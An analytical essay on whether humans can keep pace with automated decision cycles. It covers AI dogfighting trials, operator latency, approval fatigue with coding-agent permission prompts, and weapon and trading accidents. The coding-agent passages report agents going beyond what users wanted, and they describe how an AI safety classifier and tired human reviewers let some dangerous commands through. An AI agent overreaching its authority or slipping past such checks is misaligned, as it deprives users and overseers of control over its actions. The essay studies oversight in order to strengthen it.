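A contest between a computer and a pilot should be a better test, because the computer's cycle is obviously shorter. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged one in August 2020, which DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Eight teams built AI pilots for a simulated F-16, and DeMay and White's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the arena and the practice opponents. The laboratory's best opponents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties which ones to favour. They practised against older copies of themselves in simulations that ran much faster than real time.

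Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the tournament. Its program then fought five simulated duels against an Air Force pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the school for weapons instructors and wore a virtual-reality headset. Neither side started any duel with an advantage. The program won all five, and according to the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations*, Banger never fired a shot.

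The program's quick reactions must have helped, but they don't explain the rest of its record. It also shot down its rivals' AI pilots 213 times and lost 16 times, although those opponents had no human reflexes to slow them. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success to aggressive and very accurate attacks with the forward gun. A DARPA commentator quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) spoke of "superhuman aiming ability". In simulation, an AI pilot can also fly manoeuvres that a person could not physically withstand, a point that the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* takes from the writer Paul Scharre.

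DeMay and colleagues also concede that the AI pilots had "perfect state information", which they call unrealistic. The simulator gave each program its opponent's exact position and movement. Banger's headset displayed similar information, but he still had to read it. In a real fight, both would first have to find the enemy and work out what he was doing. The simulator therefore did most of the observing, and some of the orienting, for the program. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the agency's own programme manager claimed consistent victory only "in this limited environment".

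DARPA and the Air Force then moved to real aircraft. The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that software can fly it with safety pilots aboard. In September 2023 it flew against an F-16 flown by a person. DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test in the air. Officials would not say who won. On 2 May 2024 Kendall rode in the X-62A while it and another F-16 chased each other in a circle, each trying to get into position to launch a missile. Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight* reports that the contest was roughly even against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and that Kendall thought a less experienced pilot would have lost.

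The computer had gone from winning five fights out of five to about even, although it still reacted faster than a human. This is weak evidence because it comes from one flight with different software, a different weapon and an observer who already favoured AI pilots. But if the shorter cycle decided such fights by itself, an experienced pilot shouldn't have been able to keep up.

AI pilots have improved since then, and in 2026 they had to find their targets with real sensors. In April, the X-62A flew 27 intercepts over eight flights, guided by data from an infrared pod (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 jet trainer (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). The AI had to reach the right position behind or beside another aircraft, so the flights show that it can observe and steer, but not how it would fare against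 an opponent trying to deceive it.

By the autumn, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights at close range, and DARPA's next goal was combat beyond visual range. DARPA (2026) has also begun flying AI in ordinary F-16s, where the pilot can hand over control or take it back with a switch. James Valpiani, who ran that programme, said "many hard questions remain" about how such AI will perform in the confusion of war.

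In all these contests the two sides differed in aim, information and physical limits as well as in speed. An inexpensive simulator experiment could isolate the effect of speed. Two copies of the same program would fight each other, with one forced to wait half a second before each action, and the researchers would lengthen the wait until the delayed copy lost nearly every fight. They would then know how a half-second delay affects a dogfight, but not how it affects a headquarters.

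### Being ahead without going faster

The Boyd–Kuramoto model is a mathematical model of Boyd's loop in headquarters. It is based on equations that scientists use to study how separate rhythms fall into step, as when an audience begins to clap in time. Two Australian defence researchers, Kalloniatis and Zuparic, adapted these equations in *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model* (2015).

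In the model, each decision-maker is an oscillator, like a clock with a single hand. One full turn is one pass through the loop, and the hand's angle shows how far through the pass the person is. Without links to others, each hand turns at its own speed. Links between colleagues pull their hands into step, while links to the enemy pull a side's hands towards a chosen angle ahead of the enemy's. Blue is "ahead" of Red if its average hand leads Red's by a constant angle, regardless of how many turns each has made. For example, Blue might always be deciding while Red is still orienting.

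Suppose both sides have the same number of people, each side keeps its own people in step, and Red only tries to stay level. The equation for Blue's lead, a, then simplifies to

rate of change of a = g + k sin(φ − a) − k sin(a)

Here g is how much faster Blue's cycle would run if both sides were left alone, k is how strongly each side responds to the other, and φ is the lead that Blue is trying for. The lead can hold steady only if the right-hand side can equal zero, which requires

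|g| ≤ 2k cos(φ/2)

Suppose k = 1 and Blue aims for a lead of 90 degrees. With no difference in speed, Blue's lead settles at 45 degrees, because Red keeps trying to pull level. If Blue is faster by 0.71, the lead grows to 75 degrees, so speed helps. If Blue is faster by more than 1.41, there is no steady lead, and Blue's hand keeps lapping Red's and spends part of every lap behind it. When Blue aims for a larger lead, this happens at a smaller speed gap. For a target of 170 degrees, a gap of 0.18 is already too large.

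Kalloniatis and Zuparic deliberately built the penalty for lapping into the model, reasoning that when a side keeps lapping its competitor, its cycle becomes increasingly disconnected from the other's. That assumption is reasonable for a headquarters that reassesses the enemy's plans many times before the enemy has made any, but wrong for a gun, which fires another shot with each extra lap.

Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*, added a neutral population, Green, using the war in Afghanistan as their example. Red's members were slightly faster on average than Blue's, at 0.551 against 0.503, but the researchers found no settings in which Red got ahead of Blue. Blue led because, unlike Red, it was trying to lead.

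Blue could still overreach. In one set of runs, Blue kept a steady lead when it aimed for a lead of up to about 107 degrees. Between 107 and 156 degrees the three sides never settled, and beyond that Green was ahead of Blue. Zuparic and colleagues call the range in which Blue led both others and Green led Red "very narrow".

The model clarifies what being ahead could mean, but it can't show that being ahead wins battles. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) combines it with the Lanchester equations, in which each side's losses depend on the strength of the opposing force. The combined model assumes that the side ahead in its cycle has a combat advantage.

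### A race with invented numbers

A simpler calculation works for guns and other repeated acts. The military historian Martin van Creveld, whom Robinson quotes, compared the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's. Moving twice as often would give a crushing advantage between equal players, but a beginner with that advantage might still lose to a grandmaster.

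Suppose sides A and B act at random moments, at average rates r_A and r_B. Each act by A is decisive with probability p_A, each act by B with probability p_B, and an act that fails changes nothing. In any short interval, A's chance of ending the fight is proportional to r_A × p_A, and B's to r_B × p_B. So A wins with probability

r_A p_A / (r_A p_A + r_B p_B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A acts ten times for each act by B, but A's acts are right 5 per cent of the time and B's 60 per cent. Multiplying speed by accuracy gives 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so A wins 0.5/1.1 of the fights, or about 45 per cent. To break even, A's advantage in speed must equal B's twelvefold advantage in accuracy, so A needs twelve acts to one.

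This rule favors the tempo argument. Removing the town's operator makes the crew eleven times as fast against a single drone. By the rule, removing the operator is worthwhile unless the computer alone is less than an eleventh as accurate as the computer and operator together, and few operators improve accuracy that much.

The result depends on failed acts being free, and a gun that shoots down an ambulance helicopter has done more than miss. Let q be the chance that an act loses the fight for the side that made it. A then wins with probability

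(r_A p_A + r_B q_B) / (r_A (p_A + q_A) + r_B (p_B + q_B))

and A is the favourite only if r_A (p_A − q_A) is greater than r_B (p_B − q_B). Suppose one wrong act in ten is fatal to the side that commits it. For A, q is then 9.5 per cent, and for B it is 4 per cent.

| A's acts for each act by B | A wins if wrong acts are harmless | A wins if one wrong act in ten is fatal to its own side |
|---|---|---|
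| 10 | 45% | 26% |
| 12 | 50% | 27% |
| 100 | 89% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 34% |

Speed still helps A, but it can never make A the favourite, because each of A's acts is more likely to lose the fight than to win it. Speed can even hurt A against a clumsy opponent. If each of B's acts has a 10 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of losing, A wins two fights in three by doing nothing. As A acts faster, its chance of winning falls towards 34 per cent.

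The formula also treats every act as an independent attempt, but a computer that mistakes a new kind of drone for a bird will probably do so again on the next pass. Suppose again that mistakes are harmless, and that A is right 5 per cent of the time because it always recognises one enemy type in twenty and never the others. At ten acts to one, A wins 94 per cent of its fights against the type it recognises and none of the rest, which is under 5 per cent overall. More speed cannot raise that above 5 per cent, but better recognition could.

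### Where short cycles pay

Short cycles help most when acts use few resources and can be reversed, and their effects are quick and easy to see. A mistake then does little harm, and the next act can correct it. A gunner who sees his tracer rounds passing behind a drone aims further ahead, and the more often he can do this in a minute, the sooner he hits it. An officer who strikes a building chosen from a database may not learn for weeks that the entry was wrong, as with the school in Iran, so he can carry out fifty more strikes without learning from them.

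The action also has to take effect before the opponent understands it. A pilot can roll in about a second, faster than his pursuer can grasp what he is doing. An army takes months to build an airfield, which gives the enemy's staff time to study satellite photographs of it and plan a response. Making the decision to build it a day faster would not confuse them.

Speed helps a side less when it doesn't understand the contest. If a new drone keeps dodging the town's interceptors and nobody knows why, the crew would do better to spend an evening studying the recordings than to fire faster.

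The growing advantage that the Marine Corps manual describes also depends on the number of opponents. It is possible in a duel, where one side's quick moves can confuse the other. In a market with thousands of traders, a program that is a millisecond faster gets the better price each time, but its advantage doesn't grow, because the other traders are responding to the market as a whole and its speed doesn't confuse them.

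The town's gun can stop meeting these conditions overnight. It detects within seconds whether an interceptor has hit, and a hit removes the drone. But its mistakes do little harm only while civilian flights are grounded, so the speed that helps the town during a raid becomes dangerous when the airspace reopens the next morning.

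## Can people keep pace with an automated cycle?

When a town's airspace reopens the morning after an air raid, someone has to notice that an automated air-defense gun still has its raid settings and change them before it fires at an air ambulance. People who doubt that anyone can do this in time tend to say that humans are too slow. They may mean throughput, the number of decisions operators can make in a given time, or latency, the time each decision takes. A commander can raise throughput by adding operators, but extra operators barely change latency.

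### Counting cases and counting seconds

If 1,000 cases arrive in 24 hours, about the number of targets in a day of a large air campaign, one arrives every 86 seconds on average. An officer who takes 15 minutes to check each case can check 96 in 24 hours without a break. Ten officers working at once can check 960, so the backlog grows by 40 cases a day. Eleven can check 1,056, which is just enough, and keeping eleven on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 33 people.

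Even eleven officers leave little slack. If cases arrive at random and check times vary randomly around 15 minutes, the standard queueing formula puts the average wait before anyone opens a case at about 21 minutes. With 13 officers, the wait falls to about two minutes. An army that can't spare the officers can still clear the backlog by shortening the checks. A single officer can keep up with all 1,000 cases by spending 86 seconds on each. A headquarters may therefore have no backlog because it has enough reviewers, or because they spend very little time on each case.

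An AI agent that takes two actions a second illustrates the effect of latency. If it starts doing something wrong, the person watching might take 30 seconds to notice, 60 to understand the fault, 20 to decide what to do and 10 to stop the agent. With these illustrative numbers, the agent takes 240 actions in the 120 seconds before it stops. Removing the decision time alone would still leave 200 actions, although the tempo argument usually treats the decision as the slow part.

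| What changes | Seconds until the agent stops | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 240 |
| The decision takes no time | 100 | 200 |
| An alarm reports the fault at once | 90 | 180 |
| The watcher stops the agent on noticing, and works out why afterwards | 40 | 80 |
| Alarm and early stop together | 10 | 20 |

An operator saves the most time by stopping the system before working out what is wrong. Stopping does little harm if an agent is sorting files, since it can resume later, but it does great harm if the system is a gun defending a town under attack. A second operator might notice the fault a little sooner but would not understand it any faster.

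An organisation can avoid the 240 actions by making the agent wait for approval each time, but then it needs enough reviewers to keep up. If a reviewer takes ten seconds over each action, an agent that takes two actions a second needs 20 reviewers, and with only one it runs at a twentieth of its speed. Moving the person from in the loop to on the loop restores the agent's speed but brings back the problem of latency.

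### How fast people react

Reflexes account for little of these delays. Someone who presses a button as soon as a light comes on takes roughly a quarter of a second. Choosing between buttons takes longer. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, group basic research on human operators under Boyd's four stages. They describe the Hick–Hyman law, under which response time grows with the uncertainty of the choice. For n equally likely options the usual form is

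T = a + b log₂ n

Here a is the time for everything except choosing, and b is the extra time for each doubling of the options, typically less than a fifth of a second. Going from two buttons to eight adds less than half a second. Wang and Pinto describe two other delays. People take longer to hit a small or distant button (Fitts's law), and for a brief period after each signal they are slow to respond to the next one. A designer can save fractions of a second by using fewer and bigger buttons, but the drone operator would still spend most of the ten seconds judging what the blip is.

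Researchers have measured this slower kind of response in cars that drive themselves and hand control back when they reach their limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, measured from the warning or the event that required the driver to take control. Averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers who only had to brake at a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while the slowest group had a 60-second countdown. Drivers who had more time took longer, checking their mirrors or adjusting the seat, so the figures partly reflect how quickly drivers thought they needed to act.

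The conditions of the handover also made a large difference. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a visual-only warning, though only a few experiments compared them. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

Only five of those studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, notes that takeover times on the road can differ a lot from those in a simulator. It cites 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, in which drivers took 1.14 seconds on average. These were presumably test drivers with their eyes on the road, so the figure is a poor estimate for a commuter watching a film.

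Averages also hide the few drivers who take far longer than the rest. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If the times follow a log-normal curve, which is common for this kind of data, one driver in twenty would need more than 7.8 seconds. Liang and colleagues warn against basing the time allowed on the average driver, and suggest that the car instead predict how long its current driver will need and add a buffer. The buffer can also be too long, because drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it.

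Takeover time also leaves out much of what a driver has to do. In the review by Liang and colleagues, it ends at the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers generally define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than a tenth of the way. A driver can do either without knowing what is wrong. In one earlier survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, the minimum time a fully distracted driver needed to take over successfully was estimated at seven seconds; in another, ten seconds was considered adequate. At 30 metres a second, a car covers about 80 metres in 2.72 seconds and 300 metres in ten. Much of the difference between three seconds and ten is probably time to orient, so the drone operator's ten seconds seems fairly ordinary.

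### What watching does to the watcher

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, which Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents. The more an automated system can do, the more its operators' skills and grasp of the situation fade, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. Before the town bought its computer, an operator judged every blip, perhaps a hundred on a busy night. Now the computer handles 99 and passes on the one it can't classify, so the operator judges the hardest case with a hundredth of the practice. Drills can restore some of that practice, but they take some of the time the computer saved.

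In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, until the program failed. People who had lost track of the situation then took longer to decide on their own, an effect Endsley and Kiris called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. They attributed it mainly to the switch from doing the task to watching a program do it. How much control people kept over the task also affected how badly they lost track.

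The out-of-the-loop problem concerns what a person knows, whatever the written procedure allows. An operator with a working stop switch is formally on the loop and can still have the problem. An operator's latency is therefore not fixed, because it grows the longer the machine runs well without help. Someone who had followed a faulty agent's work might understand it in a minute. Someone who comes back after an hour might need five minutes, and the agent would take 720 actions before it stopped.

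Giving operators less to do does not solve the problem. Wang and Pinto cite evidence that people perform worse when their workload is very low, as well as when it is too high. An operator who is kept free for rare, important cases and has had nothing to do for six hours may be less able to judge one than an operator who has been moderately busy.

Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that something similar happens to long-term users of AI tools, including weaker analytical thinking and less skill at spotting abnormalities. Beginners may never acquire these skills. Experts are affected too, especially when they work just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Much of this research concerns chatbots or older automation, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the evidence on agents as emerging, so the size of the loss is still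 unclear.

They also describe automation bias in practice. People replace a hard check with an easy one, and rarely decide to trust a machine blindly. For example, they take a fluent style or a list of citations as a sign that an answer is accurate. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Each shortcut usually works, so people keep using it and get no warning when it fails.

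### What people do with permission prompts

Coding agents offer unusually good data on this question because their makers can count every request and reply. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. According to Anthropic, users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Until August 2026, by default, it asked the user before running a command or changing a file.

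Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude typically works for about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest one in a thousand stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened slightly. Those figures are already old. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did when users had to approve its actions. It also reports that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or users run several at once.

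People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by their 750th session they do so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same period, the share of turns they interrupt rises from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble, which would move them from in the loop to on the loop.

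That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt because they have caught a mistake. In about a third of cases the user was supplying missing information or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data can't show how many faults users missed. On complex tasks Claude also stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, so this kind of supervision depends partly on the agent recognising that it is unsure. People were also less involved in harder work on Anthropic's service for outside developers, where 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

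When the agent does ask, users almost always agree. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93 per cent, and its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97. The rate alone doesn't show whether people are reading the requests, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them. Finding out takes a test with a known right answer.

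Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment without knowing what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own customer database was at risk would probably check more carefully, though how much more is unknown. She would have to refuse about seven times as often as the testers did to catch nearly all of the dangerous commands.

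Mitchell and colleagues call this habit approval fatigue and say it arises partly because the user wants the job finished but is supposed to find reasons to stop it. The user also has to work out from a single request how far the agent has got and what might follow, with little help from the interface.

Developers report much the same about themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent, against 67 per cent for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code won't reveal these actions.

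Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, against 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These findings are a problem for rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which rely on reviewers staying aware of automation bias.

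The sample isn't representative, since Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers online and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and bot responses. Still, one finding suggests that looking at diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, could help. Developers who did so were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. They may simply be more careful, but a diff also gives a reviewer something definite to check.

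In the same survey, 69 per cent of developers agreed that nobody can review an agent's code line by line as fast as it arrives. Half said agents had reduced their workload and also rated at least five of the ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding task was understanding code they hadn't written, which fits the idea that orientation is the slow step.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants judged requests by how much an action could affect, whether it fitted the task, and how well they knew the agent. Time pressure and trust changed how closely they looked. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against programs that treat repeated approval as a preference, because a person who keeps approving requests may only be tired. A tool that learned from those approvals would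 stop asking for permission when the user was no longer reading the requests.

They also cite an experiment by a researcher named Yan that complicates the case for advance limits. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions by approving each action, relying on an automated reviewer, or writing rules beforehand about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach than either other method, and most of the overreach that went ahead did so because a person had explicitly approved it. A commander who spends an afternoon setting a threshold with advisers should do better than a volunteer writing rules for a simulated day, but the result is a reason to test the rules before relying on them.

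If people tire, asking them to review more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent. A program rates 125 actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to the reviewer. When reliability started to fall after 25 reviews, the safest policy was to send 64 per cent of the actions, which let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action let 57 per cent through.

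Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the fatigue he assumed, and that his assumption of a perfectly reliable fresh reviewer is optimistic. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they were already missing about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands near the start, which suggests the assumption is very optimistic. Sending fewer requests would preserve reviewers' attention only if they were attentive at the start.

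### Letting a machine do the checking

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which an AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they happen and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. In the test with 1,053 people, it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. Testers caught only six commands that it missed. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), programmer Simon Willison agreed that it beats asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He also noted that 11 per cent of the harmful commands would still have gone through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims.

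The earlier article on auto mode gives the check's error rates on actions that agents had attempted in real use. The check let through 17 per cent of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17 per cent figure is based on only nine missed cases, so the true rate of missed cases could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

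A check like this lets people keep pace. It runs before the action, so a blocked action does no harm while a person reviews it, and it takes up no human time until it blocks something. If a company's agents took 10,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, a check with Anthropic's error rates would block about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. At a minute per action, reviewing the blocked actions would take a person about 48 minutes a day, while reviewing all 10,000 would take 167 hours.

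About two dangerous actions a day would still get through, and nobody would be looking for them. A reviewer would have to read nearly 6,000 permitted actions at random to expect to find one. Many companies couldn't do this, because only 20 per cent of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did. The number that get through grows with the number of agents, so a hundred such companies, or one company a hundred times as large, would let through 170 a day.

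The company could have people review only the actions it can't undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by outside developers' agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones, which would take 80 minutes to review at a minute each. The figure relies on Claude's own judgement of what was irreversible, and small reversible steps can add up to lasting damage, but it suggests that the volume is manageable. The reviewer might not read all 80 requests, though, given how the testers behaved after 50.

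Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That makes sense only if they do much better than the average tester, who caught about one dangerous command in seven. They might, because they have fewer of these reviews to do and know that they matter. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for individual actions. Some users reject a plan only because they have changed their minds, but a person who asks for a different plan has at least read the first one. Claude also presents a plan once, at the start, so a user can spend five minutes on it without holding up 200 separate steps.

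In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is a sensible brake, since an agent that keeps getting blocked is probably attempting something it shouldn't. But the user may have been away for hours, and now has to work out what the agent was trying to do with less practice than before at judging its requests, a position Bainbridge described in 1983.

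So people still have a job, but it moves from checking each action to overseeing the automated check. They have to decide what counts as dangerous and measure how often the check is wrong. The random sample of permitted actions is too slow a way to measure this, but an engineer can plant dangerous actions and count how many the check blocks, just as the town's commander flies decoys past her radar. If the miss rate is about 17 per cent, a hundred planted actions would measure it to within about seven percentage points.

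That work takes days rather than seconds, and one or two people can keep up with it. They have to repeat it whenever the company changes the agent or the model that checks it, because the old miss rate may no longer apply.

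## What happened when human review was shortened or removed

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Accidents like these are among the best evidence of the value of human review, because investigators often work out what a person with more time could have known. But they are a biased sample, because investigators rarely study cases where a fast automatic shot saved a ship or a careful officer removed a hospital from a target list.

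### The Patriot batteries

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) was written by an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the crew on the loop.

An engineer told Hawley that Patriot's rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly at that height, and in a nuclear war a commander would accept almost any risk of a wrong shot. Patriot covers the lower sky, which is full of aircraft. Hawley's early studies found the rules too "brittle", meaning the computer couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic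 mode.

In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step of an interception. Patriot crews therefore switched to automatic operation, and the Army came out of the war trusting it. Hawley urged caution in 1992 but, by his own account, had no effect.

In March 2003 a missile battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two airmen. The British inquiry found that the computer had misidentified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the crew had about a minute to decide. Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot, so they told batteries to leave the computers in automatic but keep the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

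The second accident happened under this new rule. Radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He didn't know, or had forgotten, that the computers under his command would fire as soon as a launcher was available. One fired a missile that destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

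Lack of time helped cause the first accident. With a few more minutes, the crew could have asked air controllers whether a friendly aircraft was in the area. Lack of time explains the second accident less well, because the commanders had already put a person back into the process. He made the decision without understanding what his order would do, and a longer pause would have helped only if he had used it to find out which mode the batteries were in. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He thought the Army had trusted the system naively and prepared the crews badly to supervise it.

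According to Hawley, the two accidents were among eleven engagements of real or supposed ballistic missiles. If the other nine shots all stopped real missiles, the threshold rule for the town's gun implies, roughly, that automatic fire was worthwhile on average only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile land. Some generals who feared chemical warheads would have accepted that trade-off. But with only eleven engagements, the true share of wrong shots could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 50 per cent.

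Automatic fire has also saved people. On 30 January 2024, according to CNN, the destroyer USS Gravely, a type of ship with a crew of some 300, used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a mile in five or six seconds, so the crew had no time left for judgement. Patriot's record is less certain. Researchers have disputed for decades how many Scuds it hit in 1991, and Hawley declines to say.

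### The Flash Crash and the fear of a flash war

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 a fund manager's program started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission jointly reported that the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

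The instruction contained a feedback loop. Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and immediately sold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The program counted these trades as volume, so 27,000 contracts traded allowed it to sell another 2,430 in the next minute. Buyers withdrew, and the Dow Jones index of large companies fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, at its lowest. The index recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

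No person could have stepped in during those 14 seconds of the 2010 flash crash. The Chicago exchange had programmed its computers to pause trading when a cascade of orders threatened, and they paused it for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Fast trading spread the damage, but people still disagree about what started it. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and economists disagree about how much he contributed. The selling instruction was at least part of the problem, and someone could have questioned it the day before by asking how the program would behave if falling prices made trading busier.

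Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls the military version a "flash war". Two rivals' automatic systems would respond to each other until their countries were in a war that neither government had chosen. No flash war has happened, so the fear is based on the analogy with markets and on war games such as RAND's.

The analogy between a flash crash and a flash war holds for feedback, since each military system would react to a situation that the other had just changed. But a flash war would be harder to end. The Chicago exchange could stop all its traders at once, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterwards, but no one can stop two armies at once or undo their attacks. A flash war would probably be slower, though, unfolding over minutes or hours, because a battery runs out of missiles and has to reload, while a trading program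 can act thousands of times in a few seconds. That might give leaders time to telephone each other if they had kept a line open.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on an Israeli system called Lavender, drawing on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man.

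The Israeli army disputed this. It said that it didn't use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. No outsider has the records needed to resolve the dispute.

According to the officers, a check of several hundred names had found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. Checking a person's sex catches some of these errors, for example when a militant's phone has passed to his sister, but misses any man flagged by mistake because of his name or friends. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the checks would take 18,500 hours, or ten weeks for 46 officers.

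An army at war could have found 46 officers to check names, and the targets weren't fleeting, since officers said the army often bombed men at home at night. The 20 seconds per name therefore reflected commanders' decision about how much checking a name deserved, rather than a lack of time.

Much of the reported harm would also have occurred with a longer review. The officers said that in the first weeks commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. A reviewer who spent all day on one such target and identified him correctly could still have approved a strike that killed the target's neighbours, because the rule allowed it.

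### The school in Minab

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Brian Hudson writes in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes. On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran.

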